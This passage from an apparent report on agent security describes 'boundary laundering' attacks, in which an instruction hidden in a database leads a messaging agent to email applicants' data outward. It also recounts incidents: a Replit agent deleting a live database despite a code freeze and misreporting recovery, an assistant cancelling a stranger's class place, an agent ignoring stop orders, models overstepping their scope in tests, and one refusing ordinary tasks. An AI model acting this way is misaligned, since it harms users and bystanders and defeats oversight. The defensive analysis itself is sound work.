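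CaMeL sets the strictest limits on what may pass between the parts. The agencies ask for boundaries but do not forbid the Reader's text from reaching the Orchestrator's or Actuator's prompt. If the Reader summarises a hostile email and the Actuator receives the summary as an instruction, the injection may still work.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a system whose three agents closely resemble the agencies' three roles. An orchestrating agent could call one agent that read a database and another that sent emails and Slack messages. All three ran CaMeL without additional security policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

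The database agent and the orchestrating agent followed their original plans, as CaMeL requires. But the orchestrating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that sent the email. Each agent had kept outside text away from its own planning model, but the messaging agent took data from the orchestrating agent as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

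They also prove that every hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source has some request that lets outside text change an agent's plan. The proof rests on a fairly mild assumption, that users can ask any agent to pass one tool's output to another. The Rule of Two has a similar gap if a company splits a job into two sessions. A new session starts with an empty context, but any note it reads from a session that handled a hostile email should also count as untrusted.

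The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, resembles the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. An agent sends its instruction in one field and any data from tools in another. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains anything derived from a tool's output. The data keeps its tags, so policies can still use them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Each figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, out of 949.

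| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. Companies that already accept CaMeL's effect on task completion would therefore give up fairly little more for the extra protection.

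The figures for the newest models are less informative. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed for that model might work. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even with no attack, possibly because it associated the test environment with prompt injection.

### When a second agent checks the first

The agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. These controls are closer to traditional segregation of duties than CaMeL is, because the reviewers check a decision instead of doing a different job. The controls work well only if the reviewers do not make the same mistakes as the agent they review.

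Suppose the invoice agent gets 2 per cent of payments wrong and a reviewing agent misses 10 per cent of errors. If the two err independently, 0.2 per cent of payments are still wrong after the review. Now suppose 60 per cent of the first agent's errors come from a weakness the reviewer shares, and the reviewer misses all of those and 10 per cent of the rest. The table shows the result for 10,000 payments.

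| Review | Wrong payments that remain | Share of all payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2% |
| Independent reviewer | 20 | 0.2% |
| Reviewer with a shared blind spot | 128 | 1.28% |
| Two reviewers with the same shared blind spot | About 121 | About 1.21% |

In the third case, the reviewer misses 120 errors because of the shared blind spot and 8 of the other 80. Adding another reviewer of the same kind catches only about seven more. Agreement among three agents could reassure the company even though it adds little protection.

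The 60 per cent figure is an assumption, but there is evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened substantially more often with more accurate models and with models that shared a developer or underlying architecture. A company that chooses the two best models available may therefore find their errors less independent than it expects.

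*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The usual range among human forecasters, taken from other research, is 0.1 to 0.3. Using models from three different companies did not make their errors independent. Some correlation is natural in forecasting, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Neither study tested models that approve payments, so they support the general concern but not any particular figure for the invoice agent.

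The competition analysed by Dziemian and colleagues is more relevant to deliberate attacks, because many attacks that worked against one model also worked against the others. If the agent and its reviewer both read the same hostile email, one injection may well work on both.

Giving the reviewer different information is probably more useful than giving it a different model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a reviewer for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A language model acting as a classifier checks each potentially dangerous action before it happens. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. A hostile web page can therefore mislead the agent without reaching the classifier, and the agent's explanations cannot influence the classifier's decision.

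The classifier also checks tasks that one agent gives another. It does this before the handover, so that it can compare the task with what the user asked for. After the handover, the first agent's instruction looks like a request from the user, which is the same confusion that boundary laundering exploits.

In Anthropic's tests, this reviewer blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond the user's instructions. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change did not clearly authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history. Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer did not help with this type of mistake, because the user's request was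 vague.

### How carefully people approve an agent's actions

A person can also serve as the second party. Both Meta and the agencies rely on human approval where the risk is high, so it matters how carefully people read the requests.

Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission requests according to Anthropic's article on building auto mode, and 97 per cent according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate does not prove that people are careless. But 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which suggests that many found the requests a nuisance.

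An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6 per cent of the time. They rejected about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

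The combined results also suggest that people and the classifier miss some of the same kinds of dangerous commands. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (about 15 per cent), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (about 5 per cent). Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion. Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught by less than one percentage point.

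Readers have reason to be cautious about these figures. Anthropic published them to support making its classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less attentive than an accountant responsible for the company's money. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

The way a company asks for approval may matter too. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some plans because of preference rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with a long series of small requests. This gives some support to the "flight plans" that NIST mentions, especially if the software highlights any unusual payment.

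A careful employee may still know only what the agent has reported, so attention alone does not make the approval independent. When an employee phones Brook Paper to confirm a change of account, they should therefore use a number the company already had on file, not one supplied by the email or the agent.

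## Agents that do harm with permissions they rightly hold

Most of the controls described so far guard against someone trying to deceive the agent or the person who approves its actions. An agent can also cause harm when nobody attacks it, using access that its user had good reason to grant. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. In 2026 the gym-booking assistant from the Australian Signals Directorate's August notice removed a stranger from a waiting list. Nobody has reported hostile instructions in either case, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have helped.

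### A database deleted during a code freeze

Replit sells a service in which users describe an application in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an application with it. Fortune (2025) based its report mainly on his social media posts, and SaaStr published its own account. Neither includes the full exchange with the agent, so the exact cause of the deletion is uncertain.

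Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompts, and the agent still had full access to the database. SaaStr also hadn't realised that one database held both its test data and its live data.

After some of its queries returned nothing, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he restored it himself. SaaStr regards the false claim as an attempt at concealment, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain the error just as well. The agent said it had panicked, but this is weak evidence of the cause because a model generates such explanations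 the same way it generates any other text.

Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Tom's Hardware, he said separating the databases would prevent such a deletion "categorically". Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it.

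Replit took until June 2026 to complete the separation. Under an older system, an application copied from another could share the original's database, and Replit shut down the last of these shared databases that month. The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it changes the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, Replit makes the same change to the production database when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them.

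SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a code freeze, presumably because the agent can make changes again as soon as the user leaves that mode.

### A stranger removed from a waiting list

The gym case became widely known when ABC News reported it on 10 August 2026, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates it to 30 April. The user, Andrew Bird, works for a company that sells AI products. He ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use tools on its user's behalf.

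Bird asked the assistant to book popular morning classes. The assistant found that the booking system's API, through which other programs send requests, did not enforce the limits shown on the website, and it booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the assistant could move him up. The assistant removed the person in first place, then reported that it had tested the method on that person and it had worked. Bird asked it to undo the removal, but it could not.

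Bird had given the assistant permission to act for him in the booking system, but he had not asked it to cancel anyone else's place. His question about the waiting list, "can you move me up?", could be a request for information or an instruction. A careful assistant would have reported the flaw and taken no further action.

Information Age quotes a message in which the assistant told Bird that he had moved from fourth place to third, but IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says he took first. The quoted message is more convincing, since removing one person ahead of him would move him up by one. All the accounts depend on Bird, whose job made some readers sceptical. Bird's *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, published before the press coverage, describes the flaws. He wrote that the assistant could cancel other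 members' reservations but did not mention that it had done so.

Bird later told the assistant to write to the software provider about the flaws. IBTimes UK reports that one weakness in the gym's software has since been fixed, but this is unconfirmed. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot And Removes User*, the company would not discuss specific security matters.

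### What the older controls would have prevented

| Control | Replit deletion | Gym waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and production systems | Yes, for the live data | Only if the gym had offered a test copy |
| Least privilege | Yes, if the freeze had withdrawn the agent's write access | Yes, if the assistant had only had a tool for making bookings |
| A check on every request (complete mediation, zero trust) | Only with a rule that refused changes during the freeze | Yes, if the booking system had checked whose place it was |
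| Segregation of duties | Yes, if a person had to approve deletions | Yes, if Bird had to approve cancellations |
| Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy | No, because nobody borrowed the agent's authority | Yes, with a separate capability for each booking |

In the gym case, the confused deputy was the booking system. It had authority over every member's bookings and used it for someone entitled to change only his own. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, told Information Age that the system reportedly had no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's bookings. A member with some technical knowledge could have done the same by hand. The assistant's permission was valid only in that the system accepted the request, since the gym had never meant to grant that permission.

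Ordinary engineering would have prevented both incidents, so it's reasonable to see them mainly as cases of missing controls. But an agent may still be able to make a harmful choice after every fault in the table is fixed.

Suppose the booking system now checks everything, and Bird asks the assistant to make sure he can exercise on Thursday. The assistant books him into all six of Thursday's classes and cancels five of the bookings an hour before each class starts, so five other people may miss a class. Yet every booking is in his own name and inside the permitted period, and the rules allow members to cancel.

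The same can happen with separate databases. Suppose a company has an agent delete outdated customer records, and later asks it to make searches faster. The agent could do this by deleting thousands of old records that are still in use. It needs permission to delete records for its regular work, and a rule based on a record's age would allow all of these deletions.

In both examples, the agent chooses a harmful means from the actions it may legitimately take. No control in the table forbids that choice unless someone has foreseen it and written a rule against it.

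### Specification gaming and the limits of permissions

The Australian Signals Directorate classified the gym case as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention. Moving up the list achieved what Bird had asked about but harmed someone he had no wish to harm. The Replit deletion fits less well, because deleting the records achieved no stated objective and broke an explicit order. It looks more like an error that the agent's permissions made damaging.

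Specification gaming is possible because people state objectives briefly and leave out conditions that seem obvious. Suppose the company tells the invoice agent to keep the number of unpaid invoices below ten. The agent is allowed to return an invoice to a supplier if the order number is missing. It can meet the target by returning invoices that it could easily have matched to an order by the supplier's name and the amount. The suppliers then wait longer for their money, and the company can't see the delay in the number it tracks.

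A permission cannot easily prevent this kind of harm, because it specifies an operation and a resource, sometimes with conditions. A policy decision point bases its decision on the request and any recorded facts it can look up. If two requests are identical and the recorded facts are the same, the decision must be the same for both, even if one request serves the company's purpose and the other defeats it.

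An agent might return two invoices that lack order numbers, one because it cannot find a matching order and the other to get the number of invoices below ten. A policy that checks only whether the order number is missing would allow both returns.

The company can improve the policy by making the tool reject any request to return an invoice whose supplier and amount match exactly one open order. The policy can then distinguish the two invoices. Permissions can therefore express much of a purpose if someone turns it into conditions that software can check. But that person has to anticipate the harmful means, and the relevant facts have to be on record. Some facts are not recorded, such as whether an employee would consider a particular shortcut unfair to a supplier.

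Harm can also build up from actions that are acceptable one at a time. Returning one doubtful invoice is a sensible precaution, but returning 300 could damage the company's relations with its suppliers. A cap on returns would limit the damage, but the company would have to set it without knowing how many doubtful invoices will arrive.

### The agent compared with a human insider

A human accountant with the same target could return the same invoices, and some people manipulate the numbers that their managers watch. Employees' permissions have always allowed them to do more than their employers want. Companies accept this partly because most employees understand what their job is for. Deterrence, training and liability also discourage those who might ignore that purpose, but they work less well on agents.

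**Deterrence.** An accountant who returns valid invoices risks her bonus, her job and her reputation. An agent has nothing comparable to lose. The Replit agent's output called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", but the agent faced no penalty. The threat of lost business did affect Replit, which changed its product within days. Deterrence can therefore limit what an agent is able to do by influencing the companies that build and run it, but it cannot deter the agent itself from running a particular command.

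A developer can penalise harmful choices while training a model, which is a little like punishment. The penalties change the model before anyone uses it, and they work only as far as the training resembles the situation that later arises. A person, by contrast, can be deterred from something she has never tried, because she can imagine the consequences.

**Training.** An employee who deletes a database will probably remember it for the rest of her career, but an agent may start its next session with no record of the incident unless its software adds a note to the prompt. The model may fail to follow that note, as it may any other instruction. Training one employee doesn't help other firms, while correcting a model helps every customer who moves to the corrected version, though a harmful tendency in a model spreads just as widely.

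**Liability.** IBTimes UK examined three Australian criminal offences that cover unauthorised access to data or changes to it and carry maximum sentences of up to ten years. All three require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. An accountant who exploited a flaw to remove a rival from a list would usually know the change was unauthorised, but Bird had asked about a place in a class, and a program chose the method. Nobody has reported any charges. A user who knew about a flaw and told an agent to exploit it would probably be in a different legal position. The gym or the removed member might also have a civil claim against somebody, but neither incident has tested this.

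Controls designed for insiders carry over to agents much better when they don't depend on the insider's motives. A payment limit works equally well on a dishonest accountant, a careless one and an agent. Companies have to rely on such controls more heavily for agents, because agents mostly don't face the pressures that make broad permissions tolerable for staff.

### Actions that somebody can undo

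Lemkin recovered his data, but the person removed from the waiting list could only have rejoined at the back. Requiring actions to be reversible limits the harm from a bad choice, even if nobody foresaw it. The company could require approval for any change the invoice agent makes to a record unless the system keeps the previous version for 30 days, the agent cannot delete that version, and an employee can restore it within an hour.

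Replit already offers something close to this. According to its guide, the agent's checkpoints, which are snapshots of a project, include the project's connected databases as well as its code. If someone removes a whole production database, the company can restore it within seven days.

Restoring an old version can also remove good changes made since. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback as affecting the entire development environment. If a company restores its order database at 3 p.m. from a copy made at midnight, it loses 15 hours of orders unless it has recorded them elsewhere. Someone also has to notice the damage before the saved version expires. An agent that changes a few supplier addresses every week might go undetected for more than 30 days.

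The company should not rely on the agent to say what can be restored. In the Replit case, the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery, according to SaaStr, which recommends backup and recovery procedures that do not depend on the AI system's knowledge. An employee could practise restoring a backup every few months.

Nobody can reliably reverse a payment once the money has gone, or take back a contract that an agent has emailed to a competitor. Delaying some of these actions gives people time to cancel them. For example, if the payment tool holds the day's payments until five o'clock, a delay most suppliers would not notice, an employee can cancel any of them before then.

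Actions are hardest to make reversible in systems that someone else owns. The gym's software provider could have kept cancelled places open for an hour, but Bird could not add that feature. A user in his position can only have the agent's software treat every change in an outside system as irreversible, unless the system's owner has promised that it can be undone.

### Approvals, prohibitions and monitoring

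It is natural to hold irreversible changes for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human review of an agent's actions, particularly where they may involve outside services or other users. Under that rule, Bird's assistant could have searched for classes by itself but would have needed his approval for a cancellation affecting another member. Since people approve many dangerous requests when asked often, it makes sense to ask only about high-impact actions.

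Bird's assistant described its cancellation as a test, but it had a real effect on the other member, so the software has to assess the impact from the operation itself. Bird's software may have been unable to identify whose place a booking number referred to. If so, the safe choice is to hold every operation except making a booking in his name.

Explicit prohibitions take less work to add, but their value depends on what enforces them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it began deleting her emails in bulk anyway. She tried to stop it from her phone, but it ignored her orders, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

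Her case and Lemkin's eleven warnings show that a written prohibition can fail, but not how often, since nobody reports when an agent obeys. That possibility is reason enough for a company to enforce important prohibitions outside the model. A code freeze could be a switch that withdraws all write permissions until a person turns it off. A mail tool could omit the function for deleting messages. The command to stop should also work without going through the model, for example by cancelling the agent's credentials.

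Another weakness of a list of prohibitions is that someone has to think of each entry. Hardly anyone setting up a booking assistant would have thought to forbid it from removing strangers from a waiting list. A list of permitted actions would have ruled this out, because it would not have included removing other people.

Monitoring an agent for actions outside its task can catch some harmful actions that nobody foresaw. Bird's assistant was supposed to make bookings, so a monitor that compared its actions with that task could easily have flagged a cancellation. To prevent the harm, the monitor would have had to hold the request while checking it, because a single call removed the other member. Returned invoices are harder to catch because returning invoices is a normal part of the agent's work.

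A company could monitor the results of an agent's work instead of its individual actions. If the share of invoices that the agent returns rises from 5 per cent to 30 per cent after it gets a new target, somebody should investigate. The company can also measure whatever the agent might sacrifice to reach its target. If the target is to have few unpaid invoices, the company could count complaints from suppliers. These alerts come after some of the harm has happened, so they suit harm that builds up slowly.

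### Training the model and measuring how often it oversteps

Enforced limits and reversible actions reduce the damage from a harmful choice, but they don't stop the model from making it. A company therefore also needs to require that a model avoid harmful shortcuts to its objective, or ask before taking them. This requirement is model-centric, but it concerns the model's judgement rather than its resistance to attackers. Developers try to meet it through alignment training, which rewards a model for acting as its users and developers intend.

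Newer models seem less likely to cause this kind of harm. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories would usually refuse to do what Bird's assistant did. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office environments and found it significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or circumventing controls. However, Steinberger was giving an opinion, and OpenAI was comparing its own products. A company can use a relative result to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often the better one will take such actions.

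The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published account of the model's tests, cautions in a 9 September update that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Even if a model completes 1,000 independent test tasks without overstepping, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of overstepping is below about 0.3 per cent. At 0.3 per cent, an invoice agent that makes 40 payments a day would overstep about once every eight days.

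A test by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a rough idea of the rate. In 2026, the institute ran seven models on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. The agents had permission to attack only those networks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside them. Other models account for many of the 122 runs, so dividing two by that total would understate GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. If the seven models shared the runs equally, GPT-5.6 Sol had about 17 and overstepped in at most two of them, or 12 per cent. With so few runs, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1.5 and 36 per cent.

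Those figures should not be applied to ordinary office work either, because the institute had set the agents a hacking task and switched off the safeguards in GPT-5.6 Sol that detect hacking. It had also given the agents internet access without telling them exactly how they could use it, which it thinks may have contributed to the out-of-scope actions. The measured rate of such actions therefore depends partly on how clearly the operator has defined the scope. Lemkin's instructions were very clear, so clear instructions do not always prevent out-of-scope actions.

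In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes these disclosures as far more ominous than the gym case.

OpenAI now treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate risk from malicious use. In its account of preparing Astra for release, it says either could lead to severe cyber harm. Unauthorised action requires safeguards even when every user is honest.

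Andrew Kay, an engineering director at the security company Illumio, told Information Age that security can no longer depend "solely on whether an AI understands what is appropriate". A company needs both training and outside limits, just as it needs both injection filters and payment caps. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices a year, oversteps on 0.3 per cent of them, and causes an average loss of 5,000 euros each time. The expected loss is then 150,000 euros a year. A better-trained model that oversteps a tenth as often reduces this to 15,000 euros. If the company also limits each loss to 500 euros, for instance by making most changes reversible, the expected loss falls to at most 1,500 euros.

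The company can measure its own rate by giving a copy of the agent invented invoices and a shortcut, such as the option to return invoices it could have matched. If the company finds no failures in 300 trials, the rate is probably below 1 per cent on tasks of that kind. The trials need to look like ordinary work, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it does with real suppliers.
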